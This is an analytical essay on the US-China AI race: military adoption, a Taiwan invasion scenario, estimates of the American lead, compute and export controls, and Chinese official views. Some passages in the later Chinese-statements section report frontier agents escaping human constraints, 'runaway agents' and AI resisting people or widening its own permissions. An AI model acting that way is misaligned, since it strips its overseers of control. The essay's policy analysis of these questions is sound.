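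Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The Maven targeting system grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017, nine years before the war with Iran. Ukraine moved much faster because it was fighting for survival. Adoption can also speed up once the underlying system exists, since replacing the model inside Maven is far easier than building Maven.

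The best reply to Ding is that earlier technologies required people to learn new skills, but AGI would supply the skills itself. If AI could also run laboratories and factories, as Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do, it would ease nearly every bottleneck described above.

AI would take time to loosen the limits on production, because the first robots have to come from existing factories. If AI let American shipyards double their capacity every year, starting from 100,000 tons, they would need almost eight years to reach China's 23.2 million. Doubling every six months would still take almost four years. A lead of a few months in AI would end long before then, and China could apply the same methods to a much larger industrial base. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots and American factories about 34,000, according to the International Federation of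 Robotics.

The bottleneck argument is less reassuring about a Chinese lead in AI than about an American one, because China already has the factories that the US would have to build. China could therefore turn better AI into weapons sooner.

### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. To conquer Taiwan, China would have to weaken its defences, carry an army across the water, land it and keep it supplied, probably while fighting the United States.

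China would probably begin an attack on Taiwan with missiles. Airfields, ports and large radars don't move, so better AI would add little to strikes on them. Taiwan's truck-mounted anti-ship missiles are harder targets, and AI could help China track them just as it could help track mobile nuclear missiles. But China would only need to destroy enough of them for most of its fleet to get through, rather than practically all of them, as with nuclear missiles. An AI lead may help the attacker most in finding these launchers. Taiwan could respond by using decoys and moving its launchers often.

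Defence against Chinese missiles depends heavily on the number of interceptors available. Small Wars Journal estimates that the American navy had 1,160 SM-6 interceptors before the Iran war and used 190 to 370 of them in it. New ones take about four and a half years to deliver, by the same estimate. Without new deliveries, 790 to 970 remain. If ships fire two at each incoming missile, they can stop at most 485 missiles, even if every pair succeeds. AI could stretch the supply by identifying missiles that are going to miss, or by showing when one interceptor is enough, but it could not substitute for interceptors once they run out.

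During the crossing, AI would probably help the defenders more. A landing ship is large and takes hours to cross, so the defenders could find it without a superintelligence. They would have to hit enough ships despite jamming, and the guidance that works against Russian trucks would help. Ukrainian drone boats have already sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea. But the Hornet's 4.5 kilograms of explosive would barely damage a large landing ship, so Taiwan would need bigger and more expensive weapons. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the US deter or defeat a major power that has more forces.

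In most of the 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS published in 2023, the invasion failed, but the US and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the US used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. If Chinese troops did get ashore, Weisiger's analysis suggests that AI would favour well-supplied defenders, because it would make moving near their positions even more dangerous.

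An island is hard to keep well supplied. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warns that the US and China might soon exhaust their most advanced weapons and have to rely on simpler ones and on current production. China could bring new drones to its coast by road and rail, while Taiwan's allies would have to get theirs past Chinese ships and missiles. China could also stop selling components, as it has already done with key drone parts for Ukraine.

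A Chinese lead of a few months in AI would affect this battlefield mainly through software, since each side would start with the ships and missiles it had already built. A software update can still matter a great deal. If new guidance software made China's existing drones twice as accurate on the first day, Taiwan might have no time to find a countermeasure. But China would need to have the drones in place already, and to have tested the software against realistic jamming without revealing it.

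## How large the US lead is and what slowing down would cost

Premise 2 is that China takes the lead if American developers hold back. Whether this would happen depends on how far ahead the Americans are, and estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure.

### Why estimates of the lead differ

The simplest measure of the US lead is the difference between the best American and Chinese models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind the best American one, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench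 benchmark and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. This 2.3-point gap can't be converted into time. Once models answer most of a test correctly, the remaining questions may be the hardest, so closing a small gap could take a month or a year.

A gap in months is more useful for judging a slowdown. To calculate it, an analyst looks up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces). On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index designed to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

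When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It grew to 93 over the next 29 days because nobody released a better open-weight model. Measured this way, the gap grows by one day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so an analyst who measures on a release day will find a shorter lead than one who measured the week before.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and well behind Kimi. Some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed, so China may be closer to the frontier than its open models are. Other estimates of the open-weight lag are a little longer than Raschka's. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months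 by comparing the length of the tasks models can complete.

The US government's estimate is about twice as long. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a public index and puts the model 2.2 months behind.

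This is partly because CAISI used some private tests. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers because copies are all over the internet. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The size of the lead also depends on the task. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44 percent on rewriting software in a different programming language, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI combined all its results with a statistical method from school testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a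 task, so if GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 7 percent chance.

CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, although it belongs to a government that wants to be ahead. But the figure is seven months old. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months. The public evidence fits a lead of three to nine months in late 2026, and it is hard to be more exact.

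None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, although a government at war would want the best model in existence, released or not. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American developers held their models for three months before release and Chinese developers held theirs for one, the true lead would be two months longer than the public one. If Chinese developers held theirs longer than the Americans did, the true lead would be shorter than the public one. The American companies are known to have stronger unreleased models, but outsiders can't compare them with whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba has in private.

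Forecasts of the gap have also been unreliable. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but by CAISI's measure they didn't. RAND also argued that the more important American advantage was in total computing power, and that advantage is still very large.

### The gap in computing power

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a data center in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that about 113,000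 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be between 36,000 and 141,000.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a database entry updated on 27 November, lists the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5 percent.

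The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because China has other large sites and the US has only one Colossus 2. Two more Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Wang estimates that the US has about seven times as much total computing power as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one.

The United States has nine times as much computing power as China but is only a few months ahead. As a rough illustration, if the effective computing power behind the best models grows tenfold each year, counting both additional chips and more efficient methods, a country with a ninth as much would be about 11 months behind. The measured lead is shorter, probably in part because Chinese developers copy American work. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which does little to train the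 next model.

### What lengthens and shortens the lead

The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, so Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has to use older manufacturing methods. Huawei's chips will supply roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

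A slowdown in training models would not by itself lift the export controls or take away the chips American companies already have. A long halt could still hurt, because developers fund new data centres partly with revenue from new models.

Selling chips to China could reduce the lead more quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that if the US exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

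Chinese companies already get round the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The paper also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls cover selling chips but not using them over the internet, so renting chips abroad can be legal.

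Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much US compute China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, providers do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring providers to identify their customers. Until the amount is known, a ratio of seven or nine to one may overstate the American advantage.

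Chinese developers also copy the models themselves through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. Distillation costs less than original research, but it still requires many chips and access to the stronger model. A company that withholds a finished model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, therefore gives its rivals less to copy. Its lead would grow even though it would look smaller in public rankings.

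Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model at once instead of spending months imitating it. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not necessarily learn how to train the next one. But the victim would lose its whole lead in that model, no matter how fast its researchers had been working.

Published research spreads progress more slowly, and legally. A paper that explains a better training method can save a competitor months of experiments. American companies that publish their weights give Chinese engineers a working model to study, and Moonshot does the same for American engineers. Developers could therefore help preserve the lead without training models faster, by guarding their weights, publishing less and checking more carefully who opens accounts.

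### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argues for tighter controls in its May 2026 paper, which describes two possible versions of 2028. It expects AI to be transformative by then in both. The company has a stake in the subject, since Chinese developers compete with it and, by its account, copy its models.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the US closes the gaps in its export controls and suppresses distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing, so when an American company releases a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The US uses AI to secure its networks, and its advantage deters aggression. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were far behind.

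In the other version, the US leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that buy them.

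Anthropic's strongest evidence is that Chinese executives themselves blame a shortage of chips for holding them back. Anthropic also argues, reasonably, that when a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make rules.

Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, thinks China's recent progress casts further doubt on whether American dominance in AI can last, 凤凰网 reports. Chinese engineers have become better at designing models for Chinese chips, and the gap in scores narrowed during a year when the controls were in force. Anthropic would answer that smuggling and distillation explain much of the narrowing. Both explanations could be right, and there is no public estimate of how much each contributed.

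Anthropic's paper presents a gap of a few months as the bad outcome for 2028, but the gap is already roughly that size. It would be more dangerous in 2028 only if the models were more powerful by then, which depends on premise 1. Every measure the paper proposes would strengthen the American position, and none would use any of the extra lead for caution, though Amodei has separately proposed slowing down within the lead.

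### How quickly a slowdown would use up the lead

A simple calculation helps show the stakes. It starts from CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead, and the other numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the US is eight months ahead of China and both are advancing at the same speed. If American developers then slow to half speed and Chinese developers don't, China gains half a month each month and catches up after 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months.

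Now suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying American work. If the US slows to half speed, China has half as much new work to copy, so its speed falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. China then closes the 8-month US lead in 8 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 32 months.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, and a fraction c of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. The rival then catches up after L / ((1 − c)(1 − s)) months. The table applies this formula to three possible leads.

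| Lead at the start | Half speed, no copying | Half speed, half copied | Complete halt, no copying | Complete halt, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The figures with copying probably overstate how long the US would stay ahead. When the US slowed down, China would still have up to eight months of existing American work left to absorb, so it could keep copying at full speed for a while. If the US went at half speed, an eight-month lead might therefore last closer to 16 months than 32. Copying could only bring China level with the US, though, so China would have to do its own work to pull ahead.

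Preventing copying would help the US more than the table suggests. If half of China's progress came from copying and the US stopped all of it, China would fall to half speed. American developers could then work at half speed indefinitely and stay eight months ahead. No security programme is likely to stop all copying, and Chinese developers would put more effort into their own research, but partial success would still let American developers slow down somewhat and keep their lead.

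Most proposed slowdowns would end before the US lead was gone. Six months at half speed would shorten the lead by three months if China copied nothing, or by a month and a half if half of China's progress came from copying. A country eight months ahead would still be ahead afterwards, but one three months ahead might lose its whole lead. Premise 2 is therefore false for a short, modest slowdown if CAISI is right about the lead, and uncertain if Raschka's figure is closer. It is correct for a complete halt of several years by one country alone.

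Parrack is more optimistic, and argues that pacing may slow the US only a little overall, or not at all. On this view, the real US advantage is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with nine times as many chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also use more AI in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

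Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If five American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project that used every chip in the country. Export controls might also fail during a slowdown. The US would then be slowing down while losing the advantage that was supposed to make it safe to do so.

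### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

The calculation above stops when the two countries are level. Many people who favour racing think the real danger comes after that, because self-improving AI would make a lost lead impossible to win back. Anthropic comes close to this view when it writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead, although it denies in the same paper that the competition has a finish line.

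AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so followers should be falling further behind if leads already worked this way, but they aren't. Epoch AI's four-month average covers a period in which AI wrote most of those companies' code. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can manage was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

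The claim that a country that is behind can never catch up also weakens the case for racing. China is behind now, so if the claim were true, the US could slow down somewhat with little to fear. To be consistent, supporters of racing have to say that leads can change hands today but will become permanent after some threshold, perhaps when AI can replace the best human researchers. That is more plausible, and it means that the timing of a slowdown matters more than its length, because the US could make up a month lost well before the threshold but might not recover one lost just before it.

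Even beyond such a threshold, self-improvement alone would not make a lead permanent, because the follower would go through the same stages a little later unless the leader stopped the follower's programme first. To make the lead permanent, an intelligence explosion would therefore have to be very fast and produce something the leader could use very quickly to stop the follower, such as a cyberattack on data centres.

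Copying would also have to stop working. It currently helps whichever country is behind. If China took the lead and kept publishing its weights, American companies could download them. China might well stop publishing then, and if it used its AI only for private research, others would have little to distil. But it would still have to protect its weights and methods from American spies for as long as the contest lasted.

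The follower must also have too little computing power to close the gap, and this is the biggest difference between the US losing the lead and China losing it. Suppose China gets two months ahead but the US still has nine times as many chips, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The US would then progress three times as fast and catch up in one month. China could stay ahead only if it reached a decisive capability within that month. The square root is a guess, and the US has not pulled away from China nearly that fast so far, perhaps because China has been able to copy it. If extra chips helped less, the US would take longer to catch up and China would have more time to act.

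The US could permanently lose its lead, then, only if China overtook it shortly before an extremely fast intelligence explosion, kept its models secret, and used them against American AI projects before the larger American stock of chips made a difference. Nobody can rule that out, particularly since nobody knows how close the threshold for such an explosion is. China might most easily get into that position by stealing the weights of the best American model at the right moment, which it could do even if American developers never slowed down.

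## What China says and does about advanced AI

Premise 3 is that China would use a lead in AI to dominate others. Whether China seeks superintelligence, whether it seeks military advantage from AI, and whether it would use a decisive advantage to dominate other countries are separate questions. A government can buy AI-guided drones without trying to build a superintelligence, and it can do both without intending to rule anyone else. People who defend the premise cite Chinese chatbots, drone contracts, speeches by Xi Jinping and the nature of one-party rule as though they were all evidence of one plan. The evidence is much better on military advantage than on the other two questions.

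### Does China seek superintelligence?

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI in the economy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 extends AI Plus, according to Yang Jianlei's essay in a Communist Party journal, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026). Yang calls AI a tool of production and warns that mistaking it for a new form of life, or for a solution to everything, could lead to strategic errors. He admits that China still depends on others for its best training chips, and recommends relying less on adding computing power. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) likewise presents AI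 as a source of economic growth, with driverless mining trucks and factory robots as examples.

Economic plans don't rule out a secret programme, and putting AI in every factory takes many of the same chips as pursuing superintelligence. Some well-connected Chinese researchers want AGI. 光明网's *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026), a digest on a state news site, summarises an article by Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who co-founded the AI company Zhipu. Tang calls AGI the commanding height of future industry, says that China still trails the world's best, and asks the state to support more exploratory research. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026), Fan Yaolin, of a research centre under the industry ministry, accepts AGI only if people can observe and constrain it. Fan criticises both those who chase benchmark records and those who call for a pause for debating how capable AI should become before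 asking whether anyone can govern it.

Company leaders are bolder. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI would be only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that developers could already see "an implementable and actionable path" to it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

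At least some Chinese developers therefore now have an interest in an intelligence explosion. But "self-training" could mean only that a model writes its own practice problems, and companies have a commercial reason to sound ambitious to investors. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly don't think about superintelligence as something beyond it. If so, they may not be planning for world-changing power, though they could still set off an intelligence explosion unintentionally.

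China's AI spending is consistent with its official plans. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for computing and AI over three years, and it has since said it will spend more, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in a single year. China's small share of the world's computing power is weak evidence about its aims, though, because American export controls would limit that share whatever China wanted. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. As far as is publicly known, the government has not pooled them in a single project, as it might be expected to do if it were convinced that superintelligence would decide the world's future. Chinese companies compete with each other for scarce hardware. Several also publish their models' weights, an odd choice for anyone who wants a monopoly, although some now keep their best models closed.

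In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter published in 2026, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this finding, agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They point out that neither country has adopted the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In the US, however, a body that advises Congress has openly proposed a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

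Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the story is told mostly by Americans, but it could still be true. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a secret Chinese programme. He first circulated the paper in 2025, before most of the Chinese statements about self-improving AI, so it describes the Chinese government better than it now describes Chinese companies. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that China almost certainly has a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That is a serious ambition, but a country could achieve it by selling good, cheap models worldwide.

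Some Chinese analysts doubt that AI deserves so much attention. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not fix AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

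### Does China seek military advantage from AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) says openly that it wants to use AI to gain a military advantage. Its theorists describe warfare as moving from a mechanised stage to an "informatised" one, based on networks and data, and then to an "intelligentised" one, in which AI helps to find targets, direct unmanned weapons and advise commanders. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligentised war was on the horizon.

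In November 2026 the PLA's newspaper compared preparing for AI-enabled war to a quiz in which the fastest contestant on the buzzer gets to answer. The article, 中国军网's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), warns that a military that starts even slightly late will find it very hard to catch up, so China has no choice but to strive for first place. The American argument for racing is the same. The article also acknowledges that some units have new equipment but still plan with the habits of mechanised war. It describes advanced weapons as scattered technological ornaments when they can't share data and their units lack trained people, and it criticises systems that never leave the laboratory or the display stand.

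*智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (李, 2026), another article in the same newspaper, proposes using simulations and linked databases to develop military theory and put it into practice. The article is abstract, and is better evidence of what PLA theorists find important than of what any unit can do.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined about 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 AI-related contracts, or about one in 200. These included contracts for drones, underwater vehicles, image analysis, equipment maintenance and electronic warfare. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. The awards averaged fewer than two per organisation, which suggests a broad effort to put AI into many systems and gives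 no sign of one giant project. The two studies counted differently, so their totals don't show how fast the effort grew.

The PLA is also interested in general-purpose models. Reuters reported in 2025 that a number of PLA tenders mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had displayed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Public records omit whatever the PLA considers too sensitive to publish, and a signed contract doesn't show that the PLA has a working weapon, but these purchases are similar in kind to the American military's.

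The US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The date is a target for readiness and does not mean Chinese leaders have decided to attack. The report describes AI as an aid to drones, intelligence analysis, decision-making and cyber operations. On this evidence, China wants battlefield advantages that could matter around Taiwan, which fall well short of the ability to disarm the United States.

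Chinese hackers may be preparing for cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure as well as for espionage. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that leaked technical documents appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing such attacks, and perhaps for training AI to help with them.

### Would China use a decisive advantage to dominate others?

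Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence "for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". Applied to China, the argument is that no voter, court or newspaper can stop its leader. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. But a dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and the possibility that they will refuse is a partial check on the dictator's power. If AI did their work, that check would disappear too.

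People who make this argument can also point to China's conduct. The government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and watched the rest with an elaborate surveillance system. It suppressed the opposition in Hong Kong. It built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims there. A 2005 law authorises force to prevent Taiwan's independence. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China cut off much of its trade with Lithuania. Volt Typhoon's hackers got into American infrastructure, and Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats that discovery as the moment when the Chinese cyber threat matured.

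This record is good evidence that China would press harder against Taiwan and its neighbours, and punish foreign critics more, if it had much better AI. It is weaker evidence that China would try to govern the United States or enslave its people. Most of China's uses of force concern territory it claims or people it regards as its own subjects. It last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It has one formal overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the US has hundreds of military sites abroad.

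Yet China has always faced countries that could retaliate, so its past restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave if none of them could. Its leaders' aims might also grow with their power, or a more aggressive leader might take over. Any American government would be unwise to let the country's independence depend on a guess about how Xi's successors will behave.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Communist Party's need to preserve its control. A party with that priority has an obvious use for AI surveillance, and might want to silence critics abroad too. But it also has a strong reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, since that would be a rival for power inside China.

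Premise 3 is therefore likely true if "dominate" means that China imposes terms on Taiwan and gets its way in Asia. If it means that China rules the world, the premise is a conjecture about how people would use a kind of power no one has ever had. The conjecture cannot be dismissed, but it rests mainly on a general distrust of unchecked rulers and very little on any known Chinese plan.

### How Chinese officials describe the danger

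Xi opened the World AI Conference in July 2026 by asking how humans should live with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an article in the state newspaper 光明日报, quotes these questions but gives far more space to unequal access to AI.

Two months later the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency, published an essay on six AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. The first is political security. He fears that hostile forces will use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The second is cyberattacks. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence of a "disruptive upgrade" in what hackers can do, though Martin notes that he did not accuse anyone of having used them against China.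 His other concerns include espionage, American technology controls and AI's effect on military operations, but he does not discuss China's own hacking.

*AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, notes that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. As security minister, Chen would be expected to put the regime first. But the internet regulator went further the day after the essay appeared, releasing a new version of its AI governance framework that identifies loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance and has no legal force.

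In mid-November 2026 the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

Readers disagree about what the phrase means and how much authority it has. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is the usual translation of "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of progress, in which case the journal was not necessarily referring to AI that builds better AI. The context supports the technical sense. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a summary that the journal's website ran on 27 November, describes signs of continuous self-evolution in advanced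 agents and signs of frontier models escaping human constraints.

The dispute about the warning's authority is harder to settle. Some readers regard it as the journal's own view and see no change in policy. The website's editors repeated the passage in the summary, which makes a slip less likely, but the journal could have published it deliberately without a decision by Xi. The warning is also only one sentence in a long discussion of deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the small number of rich countries that own most large models. The article calls for shared international governance and does not propose slowing down.

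A few days later Fang Binxing, a prominent engineer who helped design China's internet censorship system, was similarly cautious and proposed four limits on AI. In 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界* (2026), he would let an AI plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but not rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, build a self-expanding resource loop or widen its own permissions. He cited OpenAI's runaway agents as proof that the danger is real, and argued that an AI doesn't need to be conscious to resist people who get in its way. *Superintelligence development*, an interview that Macau Post Daily reprinted from the state newspaper China Daily, carries the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", though China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

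People close to the Chinese state now discuss losing control of AI in public, and the censors let them. That makes it harder to claim that only Americans worry about it, but none of their statements shows that China would accept limits on its own developers.

### How American AI policy looks from Beijing

In September 2026, American politicians and executives were arguing about whether to slow AI development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several Chinese commentators who see both positions as attempts to contain China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. In the commentators' view, officials who reject a moratorium want to preserve American supremacy by going faster, and companies that call for a slowdown want to preserve it by getting China to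 stop.

Ma has some grounds for this. Amodei's proposal for a slower pace came with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies, and he would limit any slowdown so that American companies kept their lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan was to make AI development safer while keeping China behind. But the commentators don't explain why some Americans want a halt that binds both countries, and Ma gives no evidence for his cynical prediction that no company will really slow down. The Global Times also reflects what Chinese authorities want foreigners to hear, which may differ from what officials believe in private.

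The commentators complain more broadly that Americans expect others to behave as they would themselves. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, told Qi that Americans think anyone who gets ahead "will push them down". Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that AI governance must not become a tool for locking in an existing lead, as Chen Qingrui (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Chinese officials also have grounds for worse fears. In the same month, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described a former American security official's proposal to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI.

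A Chinese planner may see an American lead much as Washington sees a Chinese one. The US has more computing power, stronger models and military bases near China's coast. Its Treasury Secretary says that nothing else would matter if the other side won, and its president says that whoever wins AI wins. Even a planner who believes that Americans mean to defend themselves, and who doesn't consider the two political systems morally equal, could conclude that China should not depend on American goodwill.

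### The security dilemma

This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and prompt it to arm. The first state sees the arming as proof of hostile intent and takes further steps. This can happen even if neither state wants war or expansion. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

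Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, which Americans could see as purely defensive. Chen Yixin saw a tool for finding vulnerabilities in Chinese infrastructure. Both were right, because the flaws that Mythos finds can be fixed or exploited. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each government therefore has to guess at the other's strength, and a cautious one will guess high.

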